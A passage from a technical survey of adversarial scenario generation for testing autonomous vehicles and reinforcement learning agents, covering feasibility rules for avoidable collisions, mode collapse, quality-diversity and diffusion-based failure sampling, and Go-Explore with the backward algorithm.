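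Tests in CARLA covered eight types of traffic scenario and three learned driving programs. ScenePilot's scenarios led to a collision in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for the next-best generator, ChatScene, which assembles scenarios from text descriptions. ScenePilot's scenarios also had fewer moments before a collision that its own score classed as impossible. Using only the risk signal or only the feasibility signal worked less well. When a vehicle ran a red light, the collision rate was 37% with risk alone, 75% with feasibility alone and 93% with both.

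The high rates come from the ten most dangerous episodes on each route, which the researchers selected. The driving programs also received only four numbers as input, one of which showed only whether a vehicle was ahead. In left turns across traffic, more capable systems crashed far less often. TransFuser, the system in the MORLOT experiments, crashed in 16% of the scenarios, compared with 4% of those from an older generator.

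Retraining provides better evidence that the collisions were avoidable, because it does not rely on the feasibility formula. Further training on ScenePilot's scenarios reduced one driving program's collision rate on unseen routes from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after training on ChatScene's scenarios. Both results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported the version with the fewest collisions among those that completed at least 30% of the route.

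*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines the largest feasible region as the set of states from which a car could still avoid a collision if it drove optimally from then on. In principle, one finds this region by identifying the worst future moment under each possible way of driving, then choosing the way of driving whose worst moment is least bad. That is impractical here, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate the calculation from 300,000 recorded interactions.

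SaFeR's adversary chooses among the 20 next movements that are most probable under a model of human traffic. If any of them leave the tested car inside the feasible region, the adversary chooses the one among these that brings the cars closest together. If they all lead outside the region, it chooses the one that reduces feasibility the least. SaFeR therefore still selects movements by distance, but only within scenarios that it classifies as solvable.

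The researchers evaluated 1,000 scenarios from Waymo's public driving data. They first had the tested car repeat its recorded path without reacting, and counted collisions. They then put a reactive planner in control and measured how often it solved the scenarios.

| Method | Collisions with a car that does not react | Scenarios the planner solved |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| SaFeR without the feasibility limit | 82.7% | 52.7% |
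| ADV-BMT, an earlier generator | 91.5% | 32.4% |

The feasibility limit lowered the collision rate by 6.6 percentage points and made far more scenarios solvable. The 76.1% was measured against a car that repeats a recorded path, so it does not show how often SaFeR makes a driving system crash. The planner solved most of the scenarios, so those were solvable but exposed no failure in that planner. The unsolved ones might reveal a weakness in the planner, or they might be impossible.

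### Disagreement about what is avoidable

All these methods replace or restrict a hand-designed distance reward with another hand-designed rule. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) call a collision avoidable if, at any instant in the two seconds before it, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. They describe these thresholds as heuristic. By this rule, 60% of the collisions they generated were avoidable on average, with 40% in one set-up and 80% in another that differed in how the tested car chose its speed.

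In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replay each collision with a reference driver in place of the tested car, leaving the adversary's path unchanged. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute the collision to the tested car. Their main reference driver follows UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping and assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds.

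The rules differ in more than reaction time. The table shows the distance a car travelling at 25 miles per hour would need to stop for a stationary obstacle under each set of assumptions. These distances exclude fixed safety margins and the time brakes take to build up force.

| Source of the assumptions | Reaction time | Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corso and colleagues | 0 s | 6.9 | 9.1 m |
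| Ghazal and colleagues | 0 s | 6.5 | 9.6 m |
| Humeniuk and colleagues | 0.2 s | 5 | 14.7 m |
| Xiao and colleagues, main reference | 0.75 s | 6 | 18.8 m |
| Ruan and colleagues | 0 s | 3 | 20.8 m |

If an obstacle appears 12 metres ahead, braking could prevent the collision under the first two sets of assumptions but not under the other three. ScenePilot assumes instant reactions, but it still has the longest stopping distance because it also assumes very gentle braking. Its "physical limit" may therefore exclude collisions that a car with ordinary brakes could avoid.

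Xiao and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference driver matters by judging the same 408 collisions with three different ones. These avoided 88.7%, 79.7% and 97.1% of the collisions. All three avoided 73.8% and none avoided 2.2%, so whether the remaining 24% counted as avoidable depended on the driver. The differences between generators were larger. With the main reference driver, only 44.8% of the collisions produced by the best of three rival methods were avoidable. A coarse rule can therefore separate a poor generator from a good one even when it is unreliable for individual collisions. The reference drivers can only brake, which probably helps explain why the main one avoided just 57.5% of collisions at roundabouts, where steering matters more.

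An adversary is also more likely than ordinary testing to exploit errors in a rule. Under Dynasto's reward, a valid collision after a cut-in at 10.1 metres earns the same bonus as one after a cut-in at 50 metres, and the closer cut-in is probably much easier to turn into a collision. The adversary will therefore tend to find failures just on the valid side of the threshold, where a mistaken reaction time is most likely to make the verdict wrong. Testers can check for this by plotting how far each failure lies from the threshold, or by recomputing the verdicts with a longer reaction time.

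Rules can also discard collisions that the tested car caused. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* excludes collisions in which another road user hits the tested car from the side or rear, on the grounds that the car could not have avoided them. But Dynasto found rear collisions that the tested car caused by merging too closely. Dynasto's rules, as printed, apply to the whole episode up to the collision, so if the adversary accelerates behind the tested car even once, any later collision is invalid, whoever causes it.

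Finally, a collision can be unavoidable and still show bad driving. Suppose an obstacle appears 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs almost 22 metres to stop, so any car with these limits will hit the obstacle. One that brakes as hard as it can hits it at 9 metres per second, while one that never brakes hits it at 15, with nearly three times the energy. A rule based only on avoidability discards both collisions and treats the two cars as equally good. Testers could distinguish them with the replay method of Xiao and colleagues by comparing each car's impact speed with the reference driver's, instead of recording only whether the reference driver avoided the collision.

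## Failures the search leaves undiscovered

A validity rule can remove worthless failures from a search's results, but it can't add failures that the search missed. The search misses some failures because the distance reward steers the adversary away from faults that occur when nothing is near the car. It would still miss others even if the reward ranked near misses perfectly. The adversary may settle on one kind of failure, start every episode from the same position, lack the actions that a failure requires, or work in a simulator where the failure cannot happen. Even a search that finds the single most likely failure can miss a kind that is much more common overall.

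### Settling on one kind of failure

Suppose an untrained adversary causes a collision with a pedestrian from the left in one episode out of 100, and with a pedestrian from the right in one out of 1,000. The odds are ten to one that it causes a collision from the left first. Training then makes the actions that led to that collision more frequent, so the adversary tries the other side less often. It may never find the collisions from the right, even if some of them are more probable than the one it found. A tester who waits for the policy to settle gets many variants of the same collision.

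In *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019) observed this tendency to converge on similar failures and concluded that such failures are of little use for judging whether a car is roadworthy. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial driving planner and still lists preventing this convergence, usually called mode collapse, as future work. It suggests rescaling the noise model during training to control how fast the search converges.

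Better exploration would not fully solve the problem, because adaptive stress testing searches for a single best path. Suppose a system can fail in two ways. Mode A has one path, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Mode B has 10,000 slightly different paths, each with a probability of 1 in a million.

| | Paths | Probability of each | Best return (log-probability) | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
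| Mode A | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Mode B | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | 1 in 100 |

A perfect search returns A, although B is 100 times as probable in total. If the engineers fix A, the failure rate falls only from 1.01% to 1%. A second search would then return one path from B, with a probability of one in a million. A tester who took that number as the total probability of B would understate it by a factor of 10,000.

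Mode B is probably more typical. A fault such as late braking usually causes a collision for a range of walking speeds and sensor errors, so its probability is spread over many paths.

### Paying the adversary for a different failure

Testers can reward the adversary for failures unlike those it has already found. In the crossing experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso and colleagues measured difference by comparing paths. They cut each path into $n$ consecutive segments and replaced each segment with its average position, $c_i$. The dissimilarity of two paths is the mean distance between corresponding positions:

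$$D(\tau, \tau') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_i - c'_i \rVert$$

If one path runs parallel to another and 2 metres to the side, their dissimilarity is 2 metres. An episode that ends in failure, which normally earns a final reward of zero, now earns

$$\frac{w}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} D(\tau, \tau_j)$$

where $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$ are the best failures found so far, up to the number that the tester wants, and $w$ is a weight that the tester chooses. The rest of the reward, including the distance penalty, stayed the same. The researchers ran tree search for the same number of iterations with each reward and asked for 25 failures.

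| Type of failure | Standard reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks up to the lead car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the lead car too closely | 0 | 6 |

The ten new failures suggest two possible weaknesses in the driving software that the standard reward had not revealed. In the other 15, the pedestrian was still at fault, because the new reward does not account for who caused a failure. Corso and colleagues left it to future work to combine this reward with their fault-based one. They report a single set of 25 failures for each reward, so the split might be different in another run.

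The new reward also means that the failure with the highest return may not be the most likely one. If the likelihood term is a log-probability and $w$ is 1 per metre, a failure with 3 metres more dissimilarity can earn a higher return than one up to 20 times as probable.

Averaging dissimilarity over all known failures can reward a repeat as much as a new failure. Suppose the adversary has found two failures whose paths are 4 metres apart. A new failure midway between them has an average dissimilarity of 2 metres, but so does an exact repeat of either one, which is 0 metres from the original and 4 metres from the other. The reward therefore favours failures outside the known range, but it doesn't favour new failures inside that range over repeats. Measuring only the distance to the nearest known failures would avoid this.

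The choice of measure also determines which failures count as different. Under this measure, a pedestrian who walks steadily across the road and one who runs steadily along the same line count as nearly the same because their segment averages are almost equal, although the car has much less time to react to the runner. But two collisions 5 metres apart count as different even if the same late braking caused both.

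### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary algorithms, builds this choice into the search itself. The tester describes each episode with a few numbers, called its behaviour, and the algorithm looks for the best example of every behaviour. MAP-Elites, a widely used version, works as follows:

1. Divide the space of behaviours into a grid.
2. Choose a stored test, alter it slightly and run it.
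3. Find the cell to which the resulting behaviour belongs.
4. Store the new test if the cell is empty or if the new test is better than the one already there.

The search can therefore keep a new kind of failure even when a failure of another kind is more severe or more probable. Novelty Search, an older algorithm, ignores quality and keeps only behaviours that are far from their nearest neighbours.

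In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues used both algorithms to test agents trained by reinforcement learning. One agent landed a simulated spacecraft, another walked on two legs over obstacles, and a third drove a taxi on a grid. The search chose only the initial conditions, such as the force on the spacecraft or the order of the obstacles, and rated a test's quality higher when the tested agent earned less reward. Each method ran 5,000 tests, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives the number of failures relative to random testing.

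| Agent | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

The evidence for diversity is weaker. For the spacecraft, MAP-Elites filled 189% more grid cells with failures than random testing did, and Novelty Search filled 138% more. Neither differed significantly from random testing on the other two agents. However, the final states of the spacecraft's failures were up to 30% less spread out than with random testing.

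The two spacecraft results are compatible because the failures differ at first contact with the ground but have nearly identical final states. Behaviour here means the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many places and then slid into the same edge of the terrain.

The choice of behaviour description also affects how many failures the search finds. Across four descriptions of how the walker moves, Novelty Search found anywhere from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing with all four descriptions.

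A method that finds the most failures may find only a few kinds of failure. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) gave five testing tools and random testing 12 hours each and grouped the crashes by how the agent moved. In the driving simulator CARLA, an updated version of MDPFuzz found an average of 291 crashes in 2 groups, while random testing found 157 crashes in about 6. These averages come from only five runs, and the crash count for MDPFuzz varied widely among them. The starting conditions that led to crashes also overlapped very little between methods, so each method missed most of those the others found. This doesn't prove that the methods found different faults, since one fault can cause crashes from many starting conditions.

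### Sampling all failures in proportion to their probability

An alternative is to abandon the search for a best failure and draw failures as often as they would naturally occur. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of a disturbance sequence, the failure distribution is

$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(x)}{P_{\text{fail}}} \quad \text{if } x \text{ causes a failure, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

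In the two-mode example, about 99 of every 100 samples from this distribution would come from B, and a set of 100 samples would have a 37% chance of containing none from A. That is a more sensible risk to take, because A is the rarer mode.

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, approximate the failure distribution with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data and is best known for generating images. Here it generates disturbance sequences with a requested robustness, the safety margin described earlier. Failures are too rare to supply the training data at the start, so the researchers approach them in stages:

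1. Draw 10,000 sequences from the ordinary disturbance model and simulate them.
2. Set a threshold below which the least robust 30% or 50% fall.
3. Train the network, then ask it for sequences with robustness between the threshold and failure.
4. Simulate these, lower the threshold and retrain on everything below it, until the threshold reaches failure.

To evaluate the results, they compared 1,000 generated failures with 1,000 true ones from random simulation. Each true failure $x_i$ has a neighbourhood $B_i$, which reaches as far as its fifth-nearest true neighbour. For $N$ true failures, $M$ generated failures $y_j$ and $k = 5$, the two measures are

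$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{some } y_j \in B_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Density is high when the generated failures lie where true ones are common, and it can exceed 1. Coverage is the fraction of true failures that have a generated failure nearby. A generator that repeats one typical failure 1,000 times can have a high density, but its coverage is close to zero.

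The table shows results for a spacecraft lander with sensor errors and for an automatic system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. Every method had the same number of simulations.

| System | Method | Density | Coverage | Samples that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Diffusion model | 0.65 | 0.876 | 67% |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.11 | 0.031 | 91% |
| F-16 | Diffusion model | 0.89 | 0.981 | 69% |
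| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.16 | 0.002 | 41% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced failures more reliably than the diffusion model but covered only 3% of the true ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since adaptive stress testing looks for one likely failure and isn't meant to reproduce the distribution of failures. Low coverage also doesn't always mean that the search missed a mode. Delecki and colleagues identified two modes in the lander's failures but only one in the F-16's, so the 0.2% coverage on the F-16 means that adaptive stress testing repeated a narrow part of a single mode.

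A search with a coverage of 0.98 can likewise miss an entire mode that accounts for 2% of failures. Calculating coverage also requires a large set of true failures. For the lander, whose failure probability was 5.6 in 10 million, collecting them took two billion random simulations, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Coverage is therefore useful for comparing methods on test problems, but a tester can't normally measure it on the system that needs testing.

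The diffusion model also still relies on a hand-designed score. In the lander problem, robustness is the distance to the edge of the landing pad. If a failure mode's near misses all look safe by this measure, the early stages may discard them before the model has produced a failure of that kind. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) states that a related method, which multiplies each scenario's probability by the exponential of a score, makes failures more frequent exactly when they score higher than safe scenarios.

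A method can meet this condition overall and still suppress one failure mode. Suppose two modes each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Safe scenarios score 1, failures in the first mode score 5, and failures in the second score 0. After reweighting, failures are about 27 times as frequent in total as in random testing. The first mode is 54 times as frequent, but the second is 2.7 times rarer.

### Failures from other starting positions

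Delecki and colleagues used one fixed starting state for each problem, as did most of the searches described so far. A search from one starting state can miss failures that occur only from others. For example, a car may stop safely for a pedestrian who starts 4 metres from its lane but hit one who starts 3 metres away. The search can be repeated from a grid of starting conditions, but the number of searches grows quickly. With five variables, two values of each require 32 searches, three require 243, and ten require 100,000.

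Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained one adversary for a range of starting conditions. In their crossing scenario, the car started between 26 and 44 metres away at 8.3 to 14 metres per second, and the pedestrian's position and speed also varied. Each training episode began with random conditions within these ranges. The adversary was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. At each step it received the starting conditions and its own previous action, so it did not need access to the simulator's internal state.

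For comparison, the researchers divided the range into 32 regions and trained separate adversaries at the centre of each. A score closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Method | Collisions found, out of 32 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, separate for each centre | 21 | −146 |
| Ordinary network, separate for each centre | 29 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, separate for each centre | 30 | −126 |
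| One recurrent network, tested at the centres | 25 | −99 |
| One recurrent network, tested throughout each region | 32 | −92 |

The most likely collision was not at any of the 32 centres, so a search over the grid could not have found it. The shared network also found more likely collisions at the centres themselves, though it had not trained on those points specifically. However, it found a collision at only 25 of them, while separate recurrent networks found one at 30, so at some starting points it missed a failure that a dedicated search could find. The result of 32 out of 32 in the last row benefited from several attempts per region, of which the researchers kept the best.

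The score counts only the pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors. It leaves out how common each starting position is in real traffic, so the best-scoring collision may begin from an unusual position.

A later diffusion model samples failures from varied starting conditions. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) gave the model the initial positions and speeds of two cars at a junction and had it generate sensor errors that would make them collide. They trained a separate model for each road the other car could arrive from, and ran random simulations for three weeks to obtain true failures.

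| Other car arrives from | Failures in random simulation | Failures with diffusion model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 690,000 | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 0.78 |

The gain over random simulation ranges from about 6-fold in the north to about 150,000-fold in the south. In the west, the model missed the regions around more than half of the true failures. Wang and colleagues point out that variety can reduce the failure rate, because a model that tries many kinds of disturbance also tries more harmless ones.

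### Actions and simulators that exclude a failure

No search can find a failure that its actions cannot produce. Koren and Kochenderfer give the example of a tester who simulates thousands of pedestrians at different speeds but makes them all walk in a straight line. This test would miss a path that bends into a sensor's blind spot. The tests of ACAS X assumed perfect sensors and obedient pilots, so they could not reveal a failure that requires a faulty altimeter or a pilot who ignores an advisory.

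Each added action variable enlarges the space that the adversary must explore, and freer movement makes it easier to produce collisions that no car could avoid. Researchers can check a restricted set of actions by testing whether some sequence of them can reproduce each known accident.

Simulator errors can both hide failures and create false ones. If the simulator does not model camera glare, the search cannot find a crash that glare causes. Wang and colleagues encountered the second problem when they found that a few unusual paths among their true failures came from abnormal steering after the cars had collided. The diffusion model did not reproduce these paths, which slightly lowered its measured coverage, even though the paths are weak evidence about the driving software. Rerunning a failure in a second simulator can expose a false one, but it cannot recover a failure that the first simulator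 excluded.

### Agents that almost never fail

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) tested four agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. Several existing tools search for tests that earn the agent a low reward. But in one task, balancing a pole on a cart, every successful test earns exactly 500, so the reward is as sparse as a reward given only for collisions.

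Their method, Prior Random Testing, uses no feedback from earlier tests. It places each new test in a large gap between the previous ones, starting with the region that a person expects to be hardest. For the cart and pole, that region contains the most extreme starting positions and speeds. The table gives the number of tests needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Agent | Random testing | Prior Random Testing | MDPFuzz | Quality-diversity search |
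|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 492 | 63 | 2,341 | 1,617 |
| Spacecraft | 533 | 70 | 616 | 567 |
| Car in a valley | 2,177 | 444 | 96 | 656 |
| Humanoid robot | 1,261 | 525 | 1,268 | 1,789 |

Even spacing alone cannot account for the savings of 80–87% on the first three agents. If one in 1,000 possible tests fails and nothing indicates which, independent random testing needs 1,000 attempts on average, while a method that never repeats a test needs about 500, a saving of only half. The larger savings must therefore come largely from the guess about where failures lie. For the car in a valley, the guess was slightly off and the agent's reward did lead towards the failures, so MDPFuzz needed far fewer tests.

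Quality-diversity search did no better than random testing on the spacecraft, although Mazouni and colleagues had found that it greatly increased the number of failures. The experiments used different agents and measured different things. The algorithm can slightly alter a failure it has found to produce many more, but this doesn't help it find the first. Lin and colleagues also found that, even with more tests, it entirely missed one failing region of the cart-and-pole task because it concentrated on failures it had already found.

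When each simulation is slow, a tester can use a learned model to choose which tests to run. *DREAMTEST*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), trains such a model on the tested agent's training log. From a starting configuration, the model predicts the agent's actions and their consequences step by step, and estimates whether the episode ends in failure. Ranking 3,000 configurations takes about 30 seconds, and the tester then runs only those most likely to fail, according to the model, in the real simulator.

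Out of 50 simulator runs, the best version found an average of 14.5 new failures of a parking agent, 21.5 of a humanoid robot and 12.2 of a small self-driving car. The strongest competing models found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Random testing found fewer than one failure for the parking agent and the car, and at most four for the humanoid.

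The learned model adds its own errors to those of the simulator. For example, it sometimes lets the car continue past the point where the car would really have crashed. Such errors matter little if the model still ranks dangerous configurations above safe ones, because the simulator's result overrides the model's for any configuration the simulator checks. But the simulator never checks configurations that the model wrongly ranks as safe. The model was least reliable on parking spaces missing from its training data, where it ranked a failure above a success only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

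An accurate model can also make repetition worse. For the self-driving car, Xu and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm that started from known failures. It produced about 37 failures per 50 runs, but 33 were exact copies of failures in the training log. The new failures covered an average of 1.1 groups of similar crashes, compared with 4.8 when the researchers ranked fresh configurations instead. They suggest that the accurate model kept the algorithm close to the failures it started from.

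### When a search finds nothing

An adversarial search that finds no failures does not give an upper limit on the failure rate. The rule of three, which calculates such a limit from failure-free runs, requires independent runs drawn from ordinary traffic, but an adversary chooses each scenario based on earlier ones.

Suppose a car fails once in 1,000 ordinary runs by braking suddenly on an empty road. The chance that 10,000 random runs all miss this fault is about 1 in 22,000. An adversary that always keeps a pedestrian in front of the car will never find it, even in 10 million episodes. Finding no failures this way is as consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 as with a rate of zero.

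In Lin and colleagues' experiments on the car in a valley, a test generator called G-Model ran 100,000 tests in each of 19 repetitions without finding a failure. If those had been independent random runs, each repetition would have supported an upper limit of 0.003% on the failure rate. Random testing of the same agent found 56 failures in 100,000 tests, almost 19 times that limit. G-Model's training had failed to converge, and the generator tended to produce tests at the edges of the permitted range, while the failures lay nearer the middle.

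A search that finds no failures can be evidence of safety, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the search was to find a fault that exists. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a car has a certain fault. An empty result lowers that probability to 9% if the search detects such faults 90% of the time, but only to 47% if it detects them 10% of the time. Testers rarely know this detection rate. They can estimate it by planting faults in the software and counting how many the search finds, but the estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones.

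*Part-X* (2021) describes this lack of guarantees as a major obstacle to using falsification in certification. Its algorithm estimates and bounds the probability that failing behaviour exists, and identifies the regions where it may occur.

Testers can also reserve part of their simulation budget for independent random runs. If they do 10,000 such runs and none fails, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, whatever the adversary did with the rest of the budget. This limit applies only to the simulator and traffic model used in those runs.

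## Searching without a distance reward

Removing the distance reward shows directly how much a search depends on it. Koren and Kochenderfer did this in 2020 with the pedestrian crossing. Without the distance term, nothing in the reward guides the adversary to its first collision, so reinforcement learning researchers would call this a hard-exploration problem. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that other researchers had built for video games with the same difficulty. In the longest of their three scenarios, Go-Explore was the only method that found a collision.

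### Returning before exploring

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is a standard test of hard exploration. To earn the first reward, a key, the player must climb down ladders and a rope and jump over a skull. Random play earns this reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018).

The usual remedy was to give the learner a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggests two reasons why this often fails. A learner may use up the bonus in one area, move to another and forget the way back to the first, where much remains unexplored. It also varies its actions at random to explore, which makes distant states hard to reach again. If 5% of its actions go wrong, it repeats a 50-step path correctly about 8% of the time and a 100-step path about 0.6%.

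Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached and separates returning from exploring:

1. Put the starting state in the archive.
2. Choose a stored state, favouring promising or rarely visited ones.
3. Return to it exactly, without any random variation.
4. Take random actions from there.
5. Group similar states into cells. Store each new cell with the actions that led to it, and replace the stored path to a known cell if the new path is better.
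6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose a random episode leaves the pedestrian standing in the road at step 30. An ordinary learner has to reproduce all 30 disturbances before it can try something new at step 31. Go-Explore replays them from its archive, which works only if the simulator is deterministic.

Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge when its cells came from shrunken images of the screen, compared with about 11,500 for the best method that used exploration bonuses. When Ecoffet and colleagues instead defined cells by the character's position, room, level and keys, the average rose 15-fold, to 666,474.

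### Cells for a black-box simulator

Koren and Kochenderfer wanted a method that needed no access to the simulator's state, so they could not define a cell by where the pedestrian was. They used the step number $t$ and the latest disturbance, rounded to $\tilde{a}_t$:

$$\text{cell} = \text{hash}(t, \tilde{a}_t)$$

A hash function turns its input into a short label. Each cell also stores the full list of disturbances that led to it. The search replays this list from the start, as the aircraft search did with its seeds.

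This preserves the black box but discards a lot of information. A pedestrian in the car's path and one still on the kerb share a cell at step 30 if their latest disturbances were similar. The archive keeps only one of the two histories and may discard the more dangerous one. Finer rounding makes this less common but increases the number of cells. With six disturbance variables, three intervals per variable give 729 cells per step, and five give 15,625.

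The search then chooses a cell with a probability based on its score. With the weights that Koren and Kochenderfer used, and leaving out a negligible constant, the score is

$$v_c \left( 1 + \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{n_{\text{chosen}} + 0.001}} + \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{n_{\text{seen}} + 0.001}} \right)$$

where $n_{\text{chosen}}$ is how often the search has started from the cell and $n_{\text{seen}}$ is how often it has visited it. A cell seen once and never chosen has a factor of 4.5 in the brackets. Once the search has chosen it once and seen it twice, the factor is 1.3, so most of the preference for a new cell disappears after one try.

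The estimate $v_c$ is the cell's expected return, which the search updates from the cell's own reward and its best successor. It replaces a term that favoured later levels in the video game. Until the first collision, $v_c$ contains no information about danger, because every safe episode ends with the same penalty. Returns here are negative, so turning the scores from the printed formula directly into probabilities would favour the cells with the worst estimates. Koren and Kochenderfer write that cells with high estimates are chosen more often, so their program presumably shifts the values first.

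### Training from the end of a failure

Go-Explore's random actions can find a collision, but usually an improbable one. Its second phase improves the result with the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen developed to learn a game from one recorded demonstration. Training starts just before the end of the recording, where success takes only an action or two. Each time the learner succeeds often enough, its starting point moves earlier in the recording, until it can play from the beginning.

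In a task with $N$ steps and two possible actions at each, where one wrong action ends the attempt, a random learner needs about $2^N$ attempts to succeed once, or about a million for $N = 20$. A learner that works backwards from the end always knows the rest of the path and has only one new action to learn at each stage. Salimans and Chen show that training time then grows with $N^2$ instead of exponentially.

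In failure search, the recording is a collision that the adversary has already found. The learner starts a moment before impact and maximises the usual reward instead of imitating the recorded disturbances, so it can replace an abrupt swerve with a more probable movement that still causes a collision.

Salimans and Chen moved the starting point back when at least 20% of attempts did as well as the recording, and found this adjustment crucial on difficult games. Koren and Kochenderfer instead trained for a small, fixed number of rounds at each starting point, which made the amount of computation predictable. The improved collision usually resembles the original, since training begins from points along its path. In *First return, then explore* (2020), a later account of Go-Explore, each training episode starts from one of several recordings chosen at random. Testers could do the same with collisions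 of different kinds, so the result depends less on the first one found.

### Three crossings

Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with tree search and a recurrent neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. Each method had 100 rounds of training per scenario.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | On | Off | Off |
| Pedestrian's distance from lane centre | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
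| Steps | 50 of 0.1 s | 50 of 0.1 s | 100 of 0.05 s |
| Deep learner | Collision, most likely of the three | None | None |
| Tree search | Collision | Collision, more likely than Go-Explore's | None |
| Go-Explore | Collision, least likely of the three | Collision | Collision |

The backward algorithm made all of these collisions more likely. In the easy scenario, however, Go-Explore's improved collision was still less likely than the one the deep learner had found without the backward algorithm. In the medium scenario, tree search's collision was still more likely than Go-Explore's after the backward algorithm had improved both.

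In the earlier crossing experiment by Koren and colleagues, which used the distance reward, the collisions found by a neural network were more likely than those found by tree search. In the medium scenario, which did not use that reward, tree search found the more likely collisions. The missing reward could explain this reversal, but so could the harder scenario, in which the pedestrian started 2 metres further away than in the easy scenario and a collision required unlikely disturbances. Running the medium scenario with the distance reward would have separated the two causes.

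The medium and hard scenarios make a cleaner comparison because both last five seconds and differ only in step length. Shorter steps weaken random exploration, since the accelerations cancel out more. If each acceleration is independent and typically 1 metre per second squared, the pedestrian ends up about 2 metres off course after 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, but only 1.4 metres after 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. Go-Explore can return to a useful deviation and build on it, which probably explains why it could handle episodes with more steps. The collisions it found were about equally likely in the two scenarios, after allowing for the number of steps.

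"None" in the table means none within a small budget, and the other methods might have succeeded with a larger one. Each round used a batch of 500. If this counts simulation steps, as batches appear to in the group's later work, each method had about 50,000 steps, compared with 800,000 or more for the neural network in the earlier experiment. The hard scenario would then also have allowed only half as many full episodes as the medium one.

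The backward stage used a batch size of 5,000, ten times that of the search before it, so some of its benefit may come from additional training. A deep learner given the same extra training from the ordinary starting position would have been a useful control, at least in the easy scenario.

Koren and Kochenderfer also report no repeated runs or random testing. Go-Explore draws its disturbances uniformly from the permitted ranges, so random testing with the same uniform draws would have shown how much the archive contributed. All three scenarios used one simple simulator and the same driver model as the earlier crossing experiment. The experiment shows that a search can succeed without a distance reward, but it is weak evidence about how often Go-Explore would beat other methods.

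### Choices left to the tester

Even without the distance term, the tester still had to choose by hand how coarsely to round disturbances into cells and how much weight to give rarely visited cells. Koren and Kochenderfer used settings similar to those for Montezuma's Revenge. The tester also chose the permitted range of each disturbance.

The definition of failure was also unchanged, so unavoidable collisions still counted.

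These choices are less tied to collisions than distance is. A tester could use the same cells to look for a car running a red light, which a distance reward cannot help to find. That is the best argument for the method, but the experiment did not test it, because the failure was still a pedestrian collision, for which distance is a convenient guide.

### Moving failures into a detailed simulator

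The backward algorithm has also been used to reduce the computation needed for testing in detailed simulators, which model sensors and vehicle dynamics closely but run slowly. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first trained a deep learner, not Go-Explore, to find a collision in a simple simulator. They then gave this collision to the backward algorithm as its recording in the detailed simulator.

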